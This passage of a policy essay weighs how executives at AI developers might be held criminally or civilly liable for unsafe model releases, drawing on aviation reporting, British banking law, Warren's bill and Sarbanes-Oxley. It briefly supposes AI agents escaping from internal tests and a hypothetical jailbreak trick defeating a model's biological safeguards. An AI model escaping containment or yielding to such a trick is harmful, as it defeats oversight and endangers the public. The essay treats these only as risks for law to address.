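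The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA does not fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, subject to some conditions. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

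Denmark went further in 2001, when it began to protect air traffic controllers who reported an incident within 72 hours and to punish those who failed to report. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 guide for the aviation industry, the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Most of the increase must be incidents that would previously have gone unreported, since controllers are very unlikely to have become 65 times more careless.

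Prosecution seems to have discouraged incident reporting in the Netherlands. After prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a 1998 near-collision at Amsterdam's airport, incident reports fell by about half, according to the safety researcher Sidney Dekker.

These figures measure reports rather than accidents, and reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. Removing the fear of punishment is also not enough to ensure that people report. In 2012 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that hospitals' internal reporting systems had captured only about 14% of events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often had not realised that they should report an event. An AI company can partly avoid this problem with automatic monitoring, which logs events without relying on staff to report them.

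The Dutch example is the most worrying for a strict AI law. Controllers report their own mistakes, but an AI engineer might be reporting a violation for which the chief executive could be convicted. The engineer may feel less at risk than a controller does, but the chief executive, who controls the reporting system, would feel more at risk.

### Tests designed for a courtroom

Fear of liability can also lead people to run tests that protect them but do little for anyone else. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering scans that patients did not need. The state was going through a malpractice insurance crisis, and some doctors may have exaggerated to make a political point.

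An AI company could respond to executive liability by compiling a thick file of well-known tests that its model is sure to pass. An exploratory test might find a problem nobody knows how to fix, so a cautious lawyer could reasonably question whether to run it. Kierans and colleagues describe something similar in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where researchers found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts despite formal compliance.

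A fixed list of required tests is fairer to the officer but makes this problem worse, because running other tests gives the officer no legal protection. Tsetis thinks personal liability has the opposite effect and makes people worry about whatever the list leaves out. He is more likely to be right if executives are also liable for harm, but then an executive could be convicted over a danger that nobody had known how to test for. Letting outside evaluators choose some of the tests is probably a better solution.

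### Moving the decision

A company might try to protect its chief executive by having a more junior executive sign the release approvals. The criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed drug-industry executives for *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984), and some told him of companies with a "vice-president responsible for going to jail." This person got a promotion in return for taking the risk and moved to a safer post after a few years.

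Having someone else sign the approval should not protect a chief executive who can stop a release under *Park*, because that executive has authority over the release no matter who signs. It could work under a statute that punishes only the signer. The public would then be less safe than before, since the signer might be the person least able to refuse.

If the offence covers only releases, a company can also avoid liability by keeping its best models for internal use. Kierans and colleagues cite a warning that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up research, out of regulators' sight. Liability for releases alone would give them another reason to do this. Customers could not misuse an unreleased model, but they could not benefit from it or discover its flaws either, and its agents could still escape. Applying the same testing duties to internal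 deployment would remove most of this incentive.

Moving abroad is probably less of a threat. A frontier developer would have to move its staff and find enough computing power elsewhere. It would still want American customers, and a law can apply to anyone who offers a model to Americans. American authorities used this approach against online gambling companies. In 2006 they arrested the British head of BetonSports while he was changing planes in Texas, and he later went to prison.

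It is easier for a company to withhold a product from one market. In 2024 Meta said it would not offer a new version of its Llama model in the European Union because the rules there were too unpredictable. Companies might also withhold models from an American state with a harsh law, although few would give up California.

### Who would still take the job

The people most worried about a conviction may be the ones the public would most like to have in charge. In a 2024 survey by BlackFog, 70% of security chiefs said that stories of colleagues being held personally liable had worsened their opinion of the job. People who think worse of a job don't necessarily leave it, and BlackFog sells security software, so it has an interest in security chiefs' anxieties, but the finding is plausible.

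Suppose two candidates to run releases at an AI company are equally likely to miss a required step. One thinks there is a 5% chance of doing so and being convicted, while the other thinks the chance is close to zero. The first will ask for much higher pay or decline the job, so the company may end up with the overconfident candidate. A company could make the job more attractive to cautious people by giving whoever holds it the power to delay a launch.

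Competition for staff may push AI companies to adopt safer practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, it asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy, so his account deserves some scepticism. But if careful executives prefer careful companies, personal liability would give less careful ones another reason to improve.

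Leaving a company does not always end an executive's obligations. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *FTC Holds Corporate Executive Personally Liable for Cybersecurity Failures* (2023) describes an order against Cory Rellas, head of the alcohol-delivery service Drizly, after a data breach. The order requires him to set up a security programme at any future company that collects data on more than 25,000 people if he is its majority owner or an officer with security responsibilities. Such an order may deter a careful person less than a criminal record would.

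### Rivals at home and abroad

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), each company might prefer that everyone slow down but would lose ground by slowing down alone. A Fudan University summary of a report on a possible pause likewise states that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

A law that binds every American developer largely solves this problem among them. If all of them must spend two weeks on a test before each release, the test puts none of them behind the others. An executive who wants to wait can also tell the board that competitors have to wait.

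Foreign developers are harder to bind by law. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Condon reports that President Trump has said the United States will not be "putting on brakes" while it leads China, but also that he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers.

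Tests before release would slow a company's technical progress less than delays in training would. A company can continue to develop its next model while an outside laboratory tests the finished one, so during a two-week test it would lose some sales but little of its technical lead. The more serious problem is that customers might switch to a foreign model that nobody has tested. The US government could block an online service whose developer ignored American law, but it could not easily stop people from downloading open weights, and it could not jail an executive who stayed in China. If enough customers switched, strict liability might not make the public safer, even if it made American companies more careful.

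### Drafting for candour

A legislature could encourage early warnings by copying the Danish rule. It could bar prosecutors from using a report against an officer if the company filed it within 72 hours of discovering a missed test or an escaped agent, and make failure to report a separate offence. The protection should cover only the report itself, so prosecutors could still prove the same facts with other evidence. It should not cover false reports or officers who knew of the violation beforehand. Reports could also go to an agency that does not prosecute, as in aviation, where pilots send theirs to NASA.

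The law could protect written warnings by making companies keep the raw results of required tests and file them with the regulator. Companies could not then hide the results by having a lawyer supervise the tests. Engineers' comments are harder to protect. Staff will write fewer warnings if prosecutors can quote all of them, but excluding them all may let an executive who ignored ten warnings escape punishment. The law could instead exclude a warning only if the company investigated it promptly and recorded what it did, so that an executive would be safer answering a warning than deleting it.

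## Versions that require some fault

Under strict liability, a court can convict an executive who responded to every warning as easily as one who deleted them all. Several laws and proposals would distinguish the two by making liability depend on fault. They differ in how much fault they require and in who must prove or disprove it.

### When the accused must prove care

Slabe's proposal of August 2026 is the closest of these to strict liability. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a level set by statute, and that the accused company had developed and deployed it. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence could cover agents that escape from an internal test. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm. Slabe describes this as a negligence offence with the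 burden of persuasion reversed. He does not say how large the fines should be, but notes that a court can also order a convicted company to withdraw a model or to build a compliance programme under supervision.

Slabe's template is section 199 of Britain's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, which took effect in September 2025. A large organisation commits the offence if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that nobody could reasonably have expected it to have any. The only penalty is a fine. Section 199 applies only when a person commits the fraud, so he puts an AI system in that person's place.

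Slabe rejects strict criminal liability. The U.S. Supreme Court has largely confined it to offences with modest penalties, and he thinks that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. He also argues that strict liability suits activities with few benefits, such as transporting nuclear waste, because society loses little if some of them are deterred. AI has many more uses, and a rule that convicts careful developers would deter some of the good ones. He also expects a strict offence to be politically messy to pass.

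These objections mainly concern strict liability for harm. Slabe accepts that regulatory law may impose strict liability on a developer that misses a reporting deadline or releases a model without a required audit. He does not discuss whether a light criminal penalty for such a lapse would also be acceptable.

The British model has little track record so far. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) found no publicised use of section 199 in its first year. It also notes that since June 2026 prosecutors have often had an easier route, because they can attribute a senior manager's own crime to the company. An older offence, failing to prevent tax evasion, took effect in 2017. Mayer Brown (2025) describes a case under it against an accountancy firm, Bennett Verby, provisionally set for trial in September 2027.

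The offence of failing to prevent bribery has produced more results. In May 2026 the manufacturer Ultra Electronics agreed to pay a £10 million penalty and £4.8 million in costs under it. According to Trowers & Hamlins' *Early lessons from Ultra Electronics* (2026), the investigation took eight years, although the company had reported itself. The case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a charge while the company pays and reforms. It was only the twelfth such agreement in Britain, according to New Law Journal's *Failure to prevent bribery win for Serious Fraud Office* (2026). Slabe would not regard a short list of convictions as a failure, because he wants the offence to change how companies behave. But if AI cases also took eight years, the model would be long obsolete by the time a court ruled on its safeguards.

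Slabe's offence would apply only to companies, and section 199 has the same limit. The Home Office's guidance (2024) states that the Act does not make individuals liable for failing to prevent a fraud. One of the main justifications for this kind of offence is that the company should carry the burden of proof because it has the evidence. Extending the offence to officers would weaken that justification, because an officer may not have the evidence. Suppose a company dismisses its head of releases after a disaster. The company keeps the test logs and internal messages, and it has a reason to blame the person it dismissed, who has to prove that they were careful. A fair version would at least give the officer a right to the company's records.

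Reversing the burden of proof for officers would probably be constitutional in the United States. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state make the accused prove a defence as long as prosecutors still had to prove every element of the crime. But a court could then jail an officer whom jurors thought just as likely to have been careful as careless.

In 2019, during the inquiry discussed in *Individual Liability for Corporate Misconduct* (2020), the Australian Law Reform Commission proposed a compromise. If a company committed an offence, an officer in a position to influence its conduct would owe a civil penalty unless they proved they had taken reasonable measures. Only officers who acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly would be guilty of a crime. Reversing the burden of proof seems better suited to a civil penalty than to a crime, because an officer who was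 careful but could not prove it would lose money rather than their liberty.

### When the prosecutor must prove carelessness

Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Corporate Executive Accountability Act* (2019) would have made it a crime for an executive to "negligently permit or fail to prevent" certain violations by a company with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. It covered executives whose position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent or remedy violations, which is close to the test in *Park*, but the prosecutor would also have had to prove negligence. The maximum sentence was one year in prison for a first offence and three years for a second, the same as for the food and drug crimes.

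A jury would decide nearly the same question under Warren's bill and an officer version of Slabe's offence, but would reach different verdicts in close cases. Suppose the jurors think there is a 40% chance that an officer took reasonable care. They must convict under Slabe's rule, because the officer has not shown that care was more likely than not, but acquit under Warren's, because a 60% chance of carelessness falls far short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Under *Park*, the jurors would consider only whether the officer had the power to prevent the violation.

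The bill limited which violations counted. An officer could be guilty over a crime if the company had been convicted of it or had made a deal with prosecutors to avoid trial. A civil violation counted only if a court had found the company liable or the company had settled with a government agency, and only if the violation affected the health, safety, finances or personal data of at least 1% of the population of the country or of a state. (The 1% threshold did not apply if a court found the company liable for a violation it had committed while already under a judgment or settlement over something else.)

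These limits would fit AI badly. The state laws on frontier models are civil, so a violation would usually have to affect about 390,000 people in California, or about 3.4 million nationwide. A leak of email addresses could easily qualify, but a pathogen that killed several hundred people might not.

Counting settlements is also awkward because the executives who decide whether to settle would be deciding whether to expose themselves to prosecution. They might prolong a case that the company ought to end.

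Zalewski and Snead (2019), in *Elizabeth Warren's Bill Would Punish Corporate Leaders for Wrongs They Didn't Commit*, objected that the bill would politicise criminal law and punish executives for failing to stop other people's crimes. Their objection is stronger against *Park* than against this bill, under which a careful executive would be innocent. A better criticism is that the bill did not define negligence, so courts would have had to decide whether ordinary carelessness was enough to justify a prison sentence. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Warren introduced it, and LegiScan's *Corporate Executive Accountability Act* (2019) records no later action.

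### Named responsibility in British banks

British banking law deals with the earlier problem of identifying the responsible person. Mark Steward, then head of enforcement at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said in a speech (Steward, 2017) that staff complain of being scapegoated while regulators get blamed for letting off the people "really responsible." The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, requires each bank to record in writing what every senior manager is responsible for. Regulators must approve most of these managers before they start.

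If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager in charge of the relevant area, but they must prove that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on managers, but the government dropped that plan before it took effect, after banks objected.

A separate crime covers decisions that cause a bank to fail. Under section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, prosecutors must prove four things:

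- A senior manager took or agreed to the decision, or failed to take available steps to stop it.
- The manager was aware of a risk that carrying it out might cause the failure.
- The manager's conduct fell "far below" what one could reasonably expect of a person in that position.
- Carrying out the decision did cause the failure.

The maximum sentence is seven years. The crime seems never to have led to a prosecution.

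For an AI release, the second element, awareness of a risk, would be easy to prove. An executive whose company publishes a framework on catastrophic risks can hardly deny being aware of one, and the section does not say how large the risk must be. A conviction would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the decision fell far below what was reasonable, which is hard for prosecutors to prove and gives careful executives a good deal of protection.

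Regulators have rarely punished senior managers. Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* reports 34 investigations and one success over that period. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption later found that only 6% of investigations under the regime had led to enforcement. City AM's *UK agencies failing to punish top execs for corporate misconduct, report warns* gives the group's figures for all FCA fines from 2013 to 2022, including several years before the regime. The FCA fined 139 firms a total of £4.1 billion and fined 30 individuals in those cases, only eight of whom had been top executives at large firms.

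One of the few cases closely resembles a rushed release. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to supervise the supplier that ran the system. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without questioning them enough. An AI executive who accepts a laboratory's one-line statement that a model passed its tests might be in a similar position. The regulator had to show what a reasonable person in Abarca's job would have checked, but not that he knew the system would fail.

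Other cases have been about honesty towards regulators. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes a trend of action against senior managers who fail to disclose important information, including Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a fine and a ban against him for recklessly letting the bank send the FCA a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. Misleading a regulator is easier to prove than bad judgement about risk, so an AI regulator with similar powers might bring more cases over misleading statements than over unsafe releases.

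The British government is now loosening the regime. *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), its response to a consultation, aims to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability. Regulators could let banks make some senior appointments without prior approval. The government would also repeal the law that makes banks certify the fitness of more junior staff every year, which several banks said had become a formality. Most of the changes that regulators could make by themselves took effect on April 24, 2026 (FCA, *PS26/6*, 2026). The legislation needed for the other changes was at committee stage in the House of Lords in July (Simmons & Simmons, *SMCR+ View*, 2026).

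The written statements of responsibility would be the most useful part for AI, though the government plans to leave their details to regulators as well. A developer might have to name the executive who approves each release and the one who must keep agents contained during internal tests. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework would not have met such a rule, because it left approval to unspecified corporate bodies. Naming people takes little effort and would also help prosecutors if liability were strict.

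### A signed certificate

Under section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, prosecutors must prove that a chief executive or chief financial officer knew that the accounts they certified were false. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was willful. An officer who honestly did not know the accounts were false is not guilty under this section, and does not have to prove anything.

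Two early cases, both over a huge accounting fraud at the hospital company HealthSouth, show the difference that knowledge makes. Weston Smith, a former finance chief, pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification and went to prison for 27 months. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, went to trial and said his subordinates had deceived him. Five former finance chiefs testified against him, but in 2005 the jury acquitted him on every count. Under *Park*, Scrushy's claim that he had been deceived would not have helped him unless the deception had left him powerless.

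An AI version could require the chief executive to certify before each release that the company had run the required tests and reported the results accurately. California's SB 1047 originally required a similar certification under penalty of perjury. The requirement would be useful even if nobody were convicted, because an executive who has to sign is likely to ask subordinates for signed assurances, and someone may then notice that a test is missing. But an executive who fears prison for a knowing lie also has a reason not to ask too many questions before signing. A legislature could reduce that problem by requiring the certificate to describe how the executive checked its claims.

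### Bans, repayment and lawsuits

Civil measures need less proof than a conviction, usually that something is more likely than not, and they do not carry a prison sentence.

American courts can ban people who commit securities fraud from running public companies. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, accepted a 10-year ban in 2018 to settle a civil fraud case. An AI law could similarly bar an executive from authorizing releases at any developer. The Purdue executives' exclusion from federal health programmes shows how severe a ban can be, so requiring proof of fault first would be reasonable.

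In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Sharma proposes licensing AI engineers, who could lose their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard of care. She hopes professional standards would also help engineers resist employers who want to cut corners. But an executive could still approve a release over a licensed engineer's objections, so a legislature that adopted the idea might also want to license whoever makes the final decision.

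Recovering pay without proof of fault is easier to justify than criminal punishment without it. The Sarbanes-Oxley repayment rule is one American example. Since late 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have also had to recover excess bonuses from executives after correcting certain accounting errors, even if the executives did nothing wrong. A similar rule for AI could cover launch bonuses that a company might otherwise use to offset an executive's personal penalty.

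Victims can also sue executives directly. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California state court. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they alleged that Altman had overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o before its launch. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death.

The allegation about Altman's own conduct matters because an officer does not normally owe damages just for holding a position. The victim has to show that the officer took part in the wrongful act or directed it, which is more than *Park* requires. Even an officer who loses may personally pay little, since a Delaware company can often reimburse an officer who acted in good faith.

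### One release under each rule

In the earlier example, an officer approved a model after staff had run every test in the company's safety framework, and months later a small group used it to help make a pathogen that killed several hundred people. In a second version, a researcher had told the officer in writing before the release that a simple trick defeated the model's biological safeguards. The officer read the message, asked nobody to look into it and approved the release, and the group used that trick.

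The table assumes that each rule exists in a form that covers AI, that no law required any further tests, and that prosecutors can prove the model contributed to the deaths. The first two rows show strict liability for comparison.

| Rule | Tests met the framework, no warning | Same tests, warning ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the deaths | Officer guilty unless powerless | Officer guilty |
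| Strict liability for a missed test | Nobody guilty | Nobody guilty |
| Slabe's offence | Company probably acquitted | Company probably convicted; officer not charged |
| Slabe's offence, extended to officers | Officer probably acquitted | Officer probably convicted |
| Warren's bill | Officer not guilty | Officer guilty only if the company's violation qualifies |
| Duty to take reasonable steps | No penalty | Officer probably fined or banned |
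| AI version of the bank-failure crime | Officer not guilty | Officer possibly guilty, with up to seven years in prison |
| Certificate that the tests were run | Officer not guilty | Officer not guilty |
| Civil measures | Pay recovery possible if the law requires no fault | Damages and a ban also possible |

The acquittals in the first version would not be automatic under Slabe's offence, because a developer would have to prove both that it had followed its framework and that the framework was reasonable. The Home Office similarly warns that even strict compliance with its fraud guidance may not be enough for a company that faces unusual risks.

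In the second version, the officer did something most people would call seriously wrong, yet might not be liable under three of the rules that apply to individuals. Under Warren's bill, the company may not have broken any law the bill covers. The officer did not sign a false certificate, because the company did run the tests. The wording matters here, since the certificate would have been false if it had also stated that the officer knew of no unresolved warning about the safeguards. Strict liability for a missed test, which is the fairest strict offence and the easiest to prove, would not apply either, because the tests were run.

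A legislature could close that gap by adding a step to the list, requiring the company to investigate every written warning about a dangerous capability before release and to record the result. The officer in the second version would then be guilty under the strict rule, and an inspector could prove it from the file. But a company could satisfy the rule with a hasty investigation, and a misdemeanour penalty would seem far too light for an officer who ignored a warning that proved correct. An offence like the one for bank failures would suit that officer better, because it allows a long sentence and requires proof of serious fault.

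The rules would also produce different outcomes if a manager had hidden the researcher's message from the officer. The officer would be innocent under a certificate rule and very probably under the bank-failure test. Under a negligence rule, the verdict would depend on whether a careful officer would have set up another way for warnings to reach them. If the officer had to prove care, they would need evidence that such a channel existed and worked.

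Hindsight bias is a risk under every rule that makes liability depend on whether an officer was careless. A large developer might receive hundreds of internal warnings before a release, most of them mistaken or minor, and the jury would hear mainly about the one that came true. An officer who had asked someone to look into each warning and kept the answers would have a good defence, but one who had relied on memory might be convicted for a judgement that was reasonable at the time.
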